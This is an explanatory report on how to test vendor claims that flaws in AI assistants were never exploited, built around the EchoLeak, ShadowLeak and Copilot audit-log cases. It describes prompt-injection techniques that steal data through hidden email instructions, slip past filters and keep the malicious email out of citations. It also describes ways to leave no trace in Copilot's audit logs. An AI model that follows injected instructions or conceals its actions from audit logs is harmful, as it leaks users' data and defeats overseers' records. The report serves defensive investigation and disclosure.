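# Verifying claims that an AI vulnerability was never exploited in the wild

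## What does a vendor claim when it says a flaw was never exploited?

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner or user did not permit. For example, a login page might accept any password for one particular account. When the maker of an AI product announces a vulnerability, usually after fixing it, the announcement often includes a no-exploitation claim. This is a public statement that nobody had exploited the flaw, or that the speaker knows of no evidence that anyone had, such as "We have seen no attacks that use this bug." Customers who believe the claim will probably not search their systems for signs of theft. Most of them could not check it anyway, because most AI products run on the vendor's servers.

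Attackers have exploited a flaw in the wild when someone other than an authorized researcher or tester has used it against a real system or person. For example, a thief might use the flaw to read a stranger's mail. A security firm that uses it to read mail in its own test account has only produced a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. Another example is a video in which a test email makes an assistant reveal a planted password. Vendors and governments refer to known flaws by their number in a public system called CVE. For instance, CVE-2025-32711 is a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant.

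Many flaws in AI products are ordinary coding errors. A model-level flaw depends at least partly on how the model responds to text or other input, so it can exist even when all the code works as intended. In a prompt injection, content that the model reads contains hidden instructions, which the model follows against its user's interest. A web page might contain invisible text that directs a browsing assistant to forward the user's address book. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to produce something its developer has trained or set it to refuse, for example by presenting a request for malicious software as a scene in a novel.

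### The EchoLeak case

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It answers an employee's questions by retrieving material from that employee's mailbox, files and chats. Researchers at the startup Aim Security spent about three months studying how it works, and in January 2025 they found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an attacker steal data from it by sending an email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim does not have to click anything.

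The attacker sends an email that mentions everyday office topics and contains instructions for Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot about one of those topics. Copilot then retrieves the email along with genuine material, follows the instructions, and puts sensitive information in an image's address. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, the request sends that information to the attacker.

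According to Aim's own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Microsoft ran a filter that should have caught prompt injections, but the email passed it because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The researchers also got Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it cited. So in a successful attack, the filter would have raised no alarm and the employee would have had little reason to be suspicious.

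Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further security issues around the flaw in May. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* dates the final fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. A flaw's exposure window runs from when it became usable to when the vendor fixed it. For EchoLeak, the documented part runs from January to May, but the flaw existed before Aim found it, and neither company gave a starting date.

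Microsoft wrote in its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, that the vulnerability "has already been fully mitigated" and that there is "no action for users of this service to take." Microsoft added that it issued the CVE number to provide further transparency. The advisory also has fixed fields, including "Publicly Disclosed: No", "Exploited: No" and "Exploitation Less Likely".

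The two sentences were stock wording. A month earlier, TechBriefly (2025) had quoted them about a group of unrelated flaws in Microsoft's cloud services. They follow from a policy, which Microsoft announced in 2024 and restated in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), of issuing CVE numbers for cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to install. The sentences concern the repair, but a customer could easily take "no action" to mean there was no need to look for stolen data. The advisory contains only the one-word field on that question.

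The better-known assurance came through other channels. A Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted", and Goldman reported Microsoft as saying that its customers were unaffected. The question-and-answer section of Ravia's account includes the line "Microsoft has confirmed that no customers were affected." BeyondMachines's version was that there was no evidence of real-world exploitation. These are different claims, and none comes with a description of an investigation. Microsoft may well have investigated thoroughly, but its published statements don't show whether it did.

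Microsoft's *Security Update Guide FAQs* says the "Exploited" field is marked YES when someone exploited the vulnerability before the update was released, but it doesn't define NO. The top value on a related scale, the Exploitability Index, is "Exploitation Detected", which Microsoft defines as being "aware of an instance" of exploitation. "Exploited: No" therefore most naturally means that Microsoft knew of no case when it published.

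### What "Exploitation: none" means in the public record

EchoLeak's CVE record seems to independently support the vendor's claim that the flaw was never exploited. The record, as displayed in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes the entry "Exploitation: none", which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added on 14 June 2025, three days after publication. The entry is part of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a scheme that helps organisations decide how urgently to repair a flaw.

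CERT/CC's page *Exploitation* defines the three values SSVC allows for exploitation. "Active" requires shared, observable and reliable evidence that real attackers are using the flaw, with credible public reporting. "Public PoC" means a proof of concept is public or the method of exploitation is well known. "None" means there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept. An analyst may enter "none" by default "if adequate searches are made for exploit code and none is found", which involves searching the internet for attack tools but not checking the vendor's logs.

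In its guide to the scheme, CISA (2022) says it deliberately left out an "unknown" option. When the facts are uncertain, its analysts enter the most reasonable assumption based on prior events. The guide also lists possible sources of public reports of exploitation, starting with the vendor's own notification. Few other sources are likely to exist for a product like Copilot, which the CVE record tags as an "exclusively hosted service". CISA's "none" may therefore rest largely on Microsoft's "No", so readers may be wrong to count them as two separate confirmations.

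The value can also go out of date, so CISA's guide advises analysts to time-stamp their answers. Vulners' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists exploit code for EchoLeak dated 27 June 2025, less than two weeks after CISA's decision. Under the scheme's definitions, a new assessment would probably have produced "public PoC", but the record, last updated in November 2026, still lists "none" with the original June date. None of this indicates that anyone attacked a customer, because public exploit code, as GCVE notes, does not establish exploitation, and Microsoft had already fixed the flaw by then. But "none" summarized public information on one day in June, so it cannot show what happened inside Microsoft's systems between January and May.

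### How strong are the usual wordings?

Vendors choose among a few standard formulas, which differ in what would make them false.

| Wording | What the speaker is committed to | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| "The flaw was not exploited" | No real attack took place at any time in the exposure window | A single attack, even one that left no record |
| "We investigated and found no evidence of exploitation" | Someone searched, and the search turned up nothing | Proof that nobody searched, or that the search did find something |
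| "We are not aware of any exploitation" | The speaker knows of no attack | Proof that the speaker knew of one |
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing |

"The flaw was not exploited" is a claim about what happened in the world. To justify it, a vendor needs records that cover the whole exposure window and a search that would almost certainly find any attack. Vendors of ordinary software sometimes come close to this high standard. In March 2026 researchers at the security firm Wiz reported to GitHub, which hosts software projects, that any user could run commands on its servers by adding a specially built option to a routine upload. GitHub's *Securing the git push pipeline* describes what followed. The company deployed a fix to its main site within two hours and then looked for earlier attacks. The exploit always made the server run a code path that normal operation never used, and an attacker could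 not prevent this. GitHub searched its telemetry, the data that a system records automatically about its own operation, such as how often each function runs. Every use of the path traced back to Wiz's own tests. GitHub concluded that there had been no exploitation, and readers can check its reasoning.

GitHub also limited the claim to the systems it could see. Some customers run a version of the product, GitHub Enterprise Server, on their own machines, and GitHub told them to review their audit logs, which record who or what accessed which data and when.

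A vendor that says "We investigated and found no evidence" is claiming that it searched for signs of exploitation and found none. This leaves open whether the search could have found an attack. A vendor could truthfully say the same about a flaw that was open for a year after searching the only week of records it kept. How much the claim is worth depends almost entirely on what else the vendor says about the search.

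"We are not aware of any exploitation" means only that the speaker knows of none. A company can truthfully say this whether it searched hard or never looked. The common phrase "there is no evidence of exploitation" sounds firmer, but it commits the speaker to little more if they mention no search. GCVE's glossary for user reports is unusually explicit about this, defining the label "Not exploited" to mean that the person reporting did not observe exploitation.

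A vendor that doesn't say whether a flaw was exploited has made no claim, and outsiders should not treat its silence as evidence either way. The vendor may have searched and found nothing, it may have found signs of exploitation that are still under legal review, or it may have a policy of not talking to the press.

The statement in the EchoLeak case, "No customers were affected", does not fit neatly into this order because it is about harm. It could be true even if attackers had tried the flaw on a thousand mailboxes and failed each time. Taken literally, it is as strong a claim as "was not exploited" about harm, but a weaker one about attempts. Bold wording also doesn't show that the evidence is good. A vendor that says "We investigated and found no evidence" and describes its records and method deserves more confidence than one that only answers "No" on a form.

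### Vendors and finders

The people who discover a flaw often make statements about exploitation too, and readers tend to give these extra weight because the finder is independent of the vendor. But a finder normally cannot see the vendor's records. It knows about its own tests, other people's published work, and perhaps what it has seen on its clients' systems. In Ravia's account of EchoLeak, Aim said only that it was "not aware of any customers being impacted to date" and attributed the stronger statement to Microsoft.

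A later notice can include a statement about exploitation that the finder's report did not contain. In June the security firm Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes a flaw that let an attacker steal emails and files through Copilot's search function once a victim clicked a link. The report states that Microsoft has patched the flaw but does not mention whether anyone had exploited it. Two days later ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, wrote in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) that there were no reports of active exploitation, citing a news site. That may be accurate, but neither Varonis nor a news site holds the logs needed to check whether the flaw was exploited.

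The other case concerns Apple Intelligence, whose smaller language model runs on the user's phone or computer. Researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, found a way to get instructions past Apple's filters and make the model produce output of an attacker's choosing. They told Apple in October 2025, and Apple added protections in version 26.4 of its operating systems. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* states that RSAC "has not seen any evidence of this vulnerability being exploited". The researchers had estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people used apps open to the attack, but they could not observe those people's phones. AppleInsider reported more broadly that there was no evidence of active exploitation, "so the vulnerability is still theoretical". That does not follow, because RSAC's attack had worked in 76 percent of its trials. Apple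 might know more, but it did not answer questions from The Register (2026) about the fix or the research.

Because this model runs on the device, users also stop being vulnerable at different times. A phone that still runs an older version remains open to the attack, so a statement from the day of publication cannot rule out later attacks on that phone.

### What counts as exploiting a model-level flaw?

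All these wordings assume a shared definition of exploitation. That assumption causes little trouble with a stolen password or a hijacked server, but with an AI product, a vendor and a customer can disagree about whether the same event was exploitation.

A claim that a flaw was never exploited is harder to interpret when an attack partly succeeds. In July 2025 an intruder used a poorly restricted access credential to insert malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs as a code editor extension. The code went out to users in version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) first described an attempted code change that "did not affect any production services or end-users". Two days later AWS revised the bulletin to state that the malicious code had reached users with the extension but was "unsuccessful in executing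 due to a syntax error". According to the public entry reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), however, the code does run when the extension starts, but the error makes its call to the assistant's command-line tool fail.

Whether the product was exploited depends on how the vendor defines exploitation. The intruder certainly exploited the credential. The attack on users reached their machines but failed there, and AWS found no changes to any customer's environment. A vendor could report no exploitation if it counted only harm, but would have to report a case for every machine that ran the extension if it counted attempts. AWS's revised bulletin is more useful than the first because it describes how far the attack got.

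The claim's meaning also depends on who is attacking whom. In EchoLeak, an outsider attacks a user, and customers want to know whether it happened to them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the victim, if there is one, may be the developer or a third party. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems treats the two differently. It rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data with no action by the victim, and as important if the victim has to click. It assesses harmful content separately, with no severity rating, and does not count extracting a product's system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model) as a vulnerability. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) puts the number of jailbreak demonstrations on social media in the thousands every week. Many of these are unauthorised uses of a real product,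 which would make them exploitation in the wild in the ordinary sense. But a vendor that uses "exploitation" only for attacks on other users can still say that it knows of none.

A vendor's claim also depends on where it draws the line between testing and abuse. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) opened by describing hackers who could take sensitive data from Copilot users, then explained in the next sentence that they were researchers from Varonis. Testing and abuse would look much alike in a log, because a good proof of concept takes the same steps as a real attack. GitHub could tell them apart because it knew which activity was Wiz's. If a hobbyist tries a published injection on a colleague's account out of curiosity, that is exploitation under the definition used here, since nobody gave permission, though a vendor might prefer to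 call it research.

Three properties of AI products add to these difficulties, which would exist for any software. The first is that a model may follow an injected instruction on one occasion and ignore the same instruction on the next. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. About a quarter of RSAC's attacks failed, although its 76 percent success rate is an average over 100 different prompts and so reflects differences in wording as well as chance. An investigator who finds an old malicious email therefore cannot tell from the email alone whether the attack worked. Feeding it to the model again does not settle the question, because an attack that fails now may have succeeded when the email first arrived.

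Attackers can also reword an injection without limit. Ravia notes that injections can vary enormously in topic, phrasing, tone and language, and that a reader could easily take the instructions in Aim's email as meant for a human. GitHub had one fixed trace to look for, but an investigator of EchoLeak would have to decide which emails count as uses of this flaw and which as uses of a related one. Aim reported several versions of the attack to Microsoft, so a claim that nobody exploited "the vulnerability" might cover all of them or only the one in the demonstration.

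Finally, a vendor can change a hosted product at any time without telling anyone, so the model, the filters in front of it and the rules for displaying links may all have changed between the attack and the investigation. Microsoft's April fix evidently changed how EchoLeak worked but didn't stop it, so an email that worked in March may have failed in late April, while a modified one may have succeeded. The CVE record has a dash instead of a version number for the affected Copilot product. GitHub, by contrast, listed seven numbered releases of its self-hosted product that contained the fix.

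Under a workable definition, someone exploits a model-level flaw in the wild when they give input to a system in real use, without permission, and the model's response crosses the boundary that the flaw concerns. This means that data reaches a person who should not have it, the system takes an action its user did not authorise, or the model produces something its developer set it to refuse. Input that fails to do any of these is an attempt, and damage that follows from a success is harm. Vendors leave much less room for misunderstanding when they report attempts, successes and harm separately, and state whether they count jailbreaks, than when they use "exploited" for any of the three.

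### What a checkable claim must state

An outsider can test a no-exploitation claim only if it is specific enough for evidence to disprove it. Such a claim needs six details, and the GitHub and EchoLeak statements differ greatly in how fully they provide them.

| Detail | GitHub, March 2026 | Microsoft on EchoLeak, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Cause and mechanism explained | One sentence: "AI command injection" |
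| Product and versions | Hosted services named; fixed releases numbered | Microsoft 365 Copilot, no version |
| Dates | Report and fix, with times; no start of exposure | Publication only |
| Definition of exploitation | Any use of the abnormal code path by anyone but the finders | None beyond the "Exploited" field |
| Records searched | Telemetry on that code path | None named |
| Search method | Query for every use, then match each to an account | None described |

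Versions are harder to state for AI products than for other software because the same model may reach users through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that they need to know the model, version and access channel to fix a flaw, but most flaw-reporting forms have a field only for the first of these. A claim about exploitation needs all three, or readers cannot tell which uses of the model it covers.

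The dates in a claim have to include when the flaw became usable and how far back the searched records go. Even GitHub's account gives neither. A claim can mean little if the retention period, the time for which a vendor keeps a record before deleting it, is too short. If a vendor deletes conversations after 30 days, a search in June will find nothing from March, even if someone exploited the flaw then. Some customers also have zero data retention, under which the vendor does not store their inputs and outputs after answering. A law firm might insist on this to protect its clients, and the vendor would then have no text to search for the users with the most to lose. A careful vendor states that its claim does not cover such customers.

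A description of the method should let readers judge the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would have found a single real exploitation if one had occurred. If investigators hide 20 test attacks among old records and the search finds 15, its detection probability for attacks of that sort is about 75 percent. A simpler check is a positive control, a known attack already in the records that a sound search must find. Wiz's tests served as a positive control for GitHub. The query returned them, which showed that the logging worked and that the query covered the right records. Aim's tests on Copilot in early 2025 could have served the same purpose if Microsoft still had the records and Aim had told it when the tests ran and from which accounts.

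Even when a claim includes all six details, readers must trust that the vendor searched the original, unaltered records. A tamper-evident log reduces the need for that trust because others can detect later changes or deletions. For example, each entry might include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that removing one entry breaks every code that follows. Neither Microsoft's statements on EchoLeak nor GitHub's account mentions such a safeguard.

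## Which records would show an exploitation, and who holds them?

An AI assistant that reads email answers each request in several steps, most of which can leave a record. Some records are in the user's mailbox. The administrator who manages the employer's accounts and security settings can search others. The rest exist only on the vendor's servers, if the vendor keeps them.

### One malicious email, step by step

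Suppose Dana, who works for a building firm, uses an assistant that can read Dana's mailbox and open web pages. An attacker sends Dana an email about an office lease, with hidden instructions for the assistant to find the firm's bank details and send them to the attacker's website.

When the malicious email arrives, the mail server logs the sender and the time, and the message stays in the mailbox until someone deletes it. A stored copy proves that someone attempted an attack, but not that the assistant opened the message.

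A week later Dana asks the assistant what the landlord has said about the lease. The assistant searches the mailbox and retrieves a few relevant messages, including the attacker's. If a log lists those messages, an investigator can connect the malicious email to one request at a particular time.

Software around the model then assembles the context, all the text the model receives for that request. It includes the vendor's system prompt, Dana's question and the retrieved emails. A saved copy of the context proves that the model received the attacker's instructions. Without one, an investigator has to guess whether it did, because the software may have passed on only the first few paragraphs of a long email, or a filter may have removed the hidden text.

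The model's output may include both an answer for Dana and a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as open a web page. Dana's chat history will probably contain the answer but may omit the call. The software might carry out the call, block it or fail partway, so a log of tool calls also needs to include their results.

Finally, if the attack works, a computer sends a request containing the bank details to the attacker's website. A log of the full request proves that the details were sent, but a log of just the website's name proves only that the computer contacted the site.

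| Step | Record that could exist | What it would prove | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Stored message, delivery log | Someone sent the malicious text, and when | User, administrator, mail provider |
| The assistant retrieves it | List of items accessed for each request | The assistant opened the email while answering a particular request | Vendor, and the administrator if the vendor shares the log |
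| Software assembles the context | Full text given to the model | The model received the instructions | Vendor |
| The model produces output | Saved response | Whether the model followed the instructions in its answer | Vendor, often the user, sometimes the administrator |
| The model calls a tool | The call, its inputs and its result | Whether the model attempted a forbidden action and whether the software carried it out | Vendor, and the administrator if the vendor shares the log |
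| A request leaves for the attacker's site | Network log with the full address and contents | What data left, when, and where it went | Customer if the user's device sent it, vendor if the vendor's servers did |

These records are much more useful if they share an identifier for the request. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a suspicious web request at 10:14 may be unable to tell which of several hundred conversations produced it, or whether a user asked for that page.

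The later steps of an attack matter most to a vendor that wants to rule out exploitation. Attackers have to send stolen data somewhere, so investigators can search outgoing requests, which vary less than the text of injected emails. This does not help with jailbreaks, because a user who gets a model to write malicious software may leave no trace except the prompt and the response, which only the vendor and the attacker hold.

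The table also assumes that one vendor runs the whole assistant. Many customers connect an assistant from one company to mail and files stored by another. In an investigation, one company may know which files the assistant fetched while only the other knows what the model did with them. Microsoft warns that such connectors create new ways for data to leave a customer's Microsoft 365 account and reach external systems, though it sells a competing assistant and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

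### ShadowLeak

The last row of the table was decisive in a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, a mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail. *ShadowLeak*, from the security company Radware, describes how the company's researchers used a single email to make Deep Research send personal details from a test mailbox to an outside website. The user only had to ask for a report on recent emails.

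In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through the employee's browser, so a log on the employer's network could have captured the request. In ShadowLeak, Deep Research opened the attacker's page with a browsing tool that runs on OpenAI's servers, so neither the employer's web gateway nor the monitoring software on its computers could have recorded the request. Nothing appeared in the chat window either.

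SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* relays Radware's point that the attack leaves no clear traces because the data never passes through the ChatGPT client, the app or web page on the user's side. That is true of the customer's records, but OpenAI's servers had to make the request, so OpenAI could have logged it. Neither account establishes whether it did, or how long it would have kept the log.

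A customer could still have found the malicious email in Gmail and perhaps confirmed that the user ran Deep Research afterwards. Together these would prove that the user was at risk, but not that data was stolen. In Radware's own tests, early versions of the attack failed outright, and in some later ones the agent contacted the outside website without attaching the personal details. An investigator would have needed the full addresses that the agent opened to tell whether it had sent the personal details. Even then, searching those addresses for an employee's name would have found nothing, because in the version that worked reliably the agent encoded the details before sending them.

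Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that receives vulnerability reports on behalf of companies. Bugcrowd forwarded the report to OpenAI the next day, and Radware added a more reliable version of the attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. The attack remained usable for roughly seven weeks after the report. Neither Radware nor SecurityWeek quotes OpenAI on whether anyone had exploited the flaw. If OpenAI did claim that no one had, a customer would need OpenAI's records to test the claim.

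### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot customers have audit records of their users' conversations with Copilot. According to Microsoft's documentation, each record identifies the user and the time, lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed, and can include the model's name and version. It identifies the prompt and the response by number, but the documented fields do not include their text.

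Two of the fields record whether Microsoft's software detected an attack. One covers prompt injections in items that Copilot read, and the other covers jailbreak attempts in the user's prompt. An administrator cannot use them to find attacks that the software missed. The EchoLeak email had passed Microsoft's filter, so a search for flagged items would probably have returned nothing even after a successful theft.

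For part of 2025, and probably for longer, the list of accessed files was also unreliable. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed the problem on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that relied on the log. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally recorded that Copilot had opened it, but it did not record the access if the user asked Copilot to leave out the link to the file. An employee who planned to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without leaving the usual trace. Korman first found the gap by accident, so ordinary users had probably triggered it too.

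Korman reported the gap to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case tracker still listed its staff as trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft said a full fix would arrive on 17 August and Korman could publish the day after. It declined to assign a CVE number, explaining that it gives them to fixes "when customers need to take action to stay protected."

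Korman replied that this contradicted Microsoft's 2024 policy on cloud flaws. Microsoft then gave a different reason, that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that this reason fits the policy but disagrees with the policy. On a 14 August call, Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to disclose the gap. Korman objected that some customers rely on the log to meet legal duties, such as those under US health data rules, and would not learn that it was incomplete.

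Customers needed to stop treating the old logs as complete. The argument for Microsoft's position, that they had nothing to install, does not account for this. heise online's *AI assistant* contrasts the decision with the promise of greater transparency Microsoft had made about a year earlier, after attackers stole a master key to its cloud.

Microsoft may also have had a much earlier warning. Michael Bargury, a cofounder of the security company Zenity, spoke at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reports him as saying that attackers could use Copilot to find and extract data "without producing logs". Korman and heise online both identify this as the same problem, and Korman writes that Bargury had disclosed it. Bargury told Schwartz that Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to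 find weaknesses, knew about the presentations. Schwartz's article mentions Microsoft's general work on prompt injection filters but contains no reply from Microsoft about the missing logs.

If Bargury and Korman did find the same gap, it was open for at least a year, including all of January to May 2025, when EchoLeak is known to have worked. The overlap matters because Aim's researchers had made Copilot leave their email out of the sources it cited, and a similar request made the log entry incomplete in Korman's tests. Korman tested files rather than emails, so EchoLeak may not have triggered the gap. Still, a customer that searched its audit log in June 2025 and found no sign of EchoLeak would have had less reason for confidence than it thought.

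An outside test suggests that the fix works. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, an independent writer on Microsoft's products asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and the audit record correctly listed the files. The writer also found Copilot's full response, in an easily decoded form, in separate compliance records stored in the user's mailbox. A Copilot customer may therefore hold evidence of both the retrieval and the output, in two places. Neither Microsoft's list of audit fields nor this article mentions a record of the full context that the model received.

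Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes similar, more recent gaps in the audit log for Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants. In late August 2025, Datadog's researchers made a test assistant, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged were missing, including removing the sign-in requirement and turning off conversation recording. An intruder with editing rights could have made both changes, published the assistant and questioned it anonymously. Those conversations would have left no Copilot audit record either, because Microsoft creates such records only for signed-in users.

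Microsoft rated this gap as important and fixed it by early October, and Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of change then appeared in the logs. In November, Datadog found that the two kinds an intruder would most want to hide no longer appeared reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Any customer can use Datadog's method, which works like a positive control. But the result holds only for the day of the test, since logging that worked in October had partly failed by November.

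### Why rerunning an old case may not settle it

When the original output or network log is missing, an investigator might try to recreate the event by giving the same email to the assistant again. A faithful rerun needs much more than the email:

- the exact version of the model, which the vendor may have retired
- the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools available at the time
- the settings that control how the model chooses its words
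- the user's question and any earlier conversation
- every document that the assistant retrieved, in the original order
- the filters and tool restrictions then in force
- whatever the tools returned, such as the contents of a web page

Customers rarely have all of this. Microsoft's audit records can supply the model version and the list of retrieved items, but the documented fields do not include the system prompt. The retrieved items may have changed since the attack, and the attacker may have altered or taken down the web page.

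Even a complete reconstruction can give a different result. A language model produces text in small pieces, and products usually select each piece partly at random from several likely ones, so an early difference can change the rest of the output. The safeguards around a model can also vary. Radware noticed that OpenAI's restrictions on opening suspicious addresses were applied inconsistently, and several versions of its attack worked only on some attempts.

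Repeated reruns can estimate the probability that an attack originally succeeded. If it succeeds in 30 of 100 faithful reruns, that probability is about 30 percent. Even a probability this low can matter when many people received the same email. If ten users' assistants each read it under the same conditions, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeded is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent.

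Reruns are more informative for a very reliable attack. Radware's final version of the attack email worked every time in repeated tests, so an investigator who found it in the records of a Deep Research session from July 2025 could reasonably assume that data had left. Rerunning the attack today would prove nothing about July, because Radware has confirmed that it no longer works. With a saved copy of the original tool call and its result, the investigator would not need a rerun to tell whether data had left.

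### How long the records last

Microsoft offers business customers audit logs of their employees' use of other companies' AI applications and keeps those logs for 180 days. Customers pay by the number of records and have to turn the logging on, so a company that does so after reading about a flaw will have no earlier records. The logs cover the interaction between the employee and the application, so they would not contain a request that the application provider's servers sent out, as in ShadowLeak.

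ShadowLeak shows how much the retention period matters. OpenAI marked the flaw as resolved on 3 September 2025. On that date, records kept for 180 days would have reached back to 7 March. Deep Research had launched in February, so they would have covered most of the period when an attack was conceivable. Records kept for 30 days would have reached back only to 4 August, around the time of the fix, and would have held almost nothing from the exposure window.

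A vendor may also keep several copies of the same conversation under different rules. A copy may remain in an operational log after the user deletes the chat from the visible history, and the vendor might keep conversations longer if its abuse monitoring has flagged them. A vendor that claims to have searched its records should therefore say which copies it searched.

When a vendor keeps records for abuse monitoring, it may retain only flagged conversations past the normal deletion date. Its oldest records would then all be cases that its software already found suspicious. The software often misses successful injections, so the vendor would have deleted those records on schedule. A search of the remaining conversations could appear to cover a very long period and still miss every real attack.

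### Privacy and proof

The records that would best prove or disprove an attack are among the most sensitive a vendor could hold. Dana's saved context contains the firm's emails, perhaps with salaries or medical details unrelated to the question. If the vendor saves the context of every request, it creates a second copy of much of its customers' correspondence, which its own staff might misuse or an intruder might steal. A customer that wants proof about past attacks has to accept some of that risk.

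Keeping records can also create legal risks for the customer. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that logs of Copilot's activity could widen legal discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. If a log lists a file that Copilot opened while looking for an answer, the opposing side could demand that file, even if the employee never read it.

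Vendors can reduce the conflict by storing less than the full text. For instance, a vendor could keep the address of every outgoing request for a year but delete conversations after a month. It could also keep a fingerprint of each document the model read, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text changes. An investigator who later found a malicious email in a mailbox could calculate its fingerprint and check whether the model had received it. This works only for exact copies of a known email, so someone searching for unknown variants of an attack would still need the text. Addresses can be sensitive too, since in a successful theft they contain the stolen data.

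Zero data retention protects the customer well against a later theft from the vendor's archive, but it leaves the vendor no past conversations to search when a researcher reports a new flaw. The vendor's filters may have checked each conversation as it happened, but only for attacks they were built to recognise at the time.

Who can fill the gap depends on how the customer uses the model. Some customers build their own application and call the vendor's model through an API. Their software assembles the context, receives the output and often runs the tools, so they can keep nearly every record in the table themselves. Zero data retention then moves the evidence, and the duty to protect it, from the vendor to them. A customer that uses a finished assistant on the vendor's servers cannot do this, because it never sees the context or the network requests. A law firm could sensibly choose zero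 data retention in either case, but in the second it would lose most of its ability to find out later whether an attack succeeded.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some vendors and customers to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations where the system presents a risk, and monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use.

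Two further articles set the retention period. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers (those who develop a system or market it under their own name) to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. Both duties cover only logs under that party's control, and other laws, especially those on data protection, can change the period. A deployer of a hosted assistant may control very few of the logs, so the provider would have to keep most of them.

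The Act classes two groups of systems as "high-risk". Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An assistant that summarises office email does not become high-risk just because it handles confidential data, so these articles would probably not have applied to Copilot or Deep Research in the cases described above.

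None of the three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

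Even for the systems it covers, Article 12 does not specify most of what a log must contain. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the input data that produced a match. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for compliance when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confused roles and poor oversight. Those logs would provide most of what an investigation of prompt injection needs. But Article 12 does not expressly require a provider to save the text a model received or the addresses it contacted, so a provider might comply and still be unable to say whether an attacker had exploited a flaw.

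## How are old records searched, and how much does an empty search prove?

Suppose a researcher tells the vendor of Dana's assistant how the attack in the office lease email worked. The vendor fixes the flaw and wants to know whether anyone exploited it earlier. Its investigators have some months of stored conversations and one example of an attack that could take many other forms. They can run several kinds of search, from quick and narrow to slow and broad.

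### From exact wording to meaning

The easiest search looks for exact text from the researcher's report, such as the address of the website that received the stolen data or an odd phrase in the hidden instructions. A computer can check a billion conversations for a fixed string fairly quickly, and nearly every match will be relevant. But the search finds only close copies of the email in the report. An attacker who had discovered the flaw independently would have used a different website and different words.

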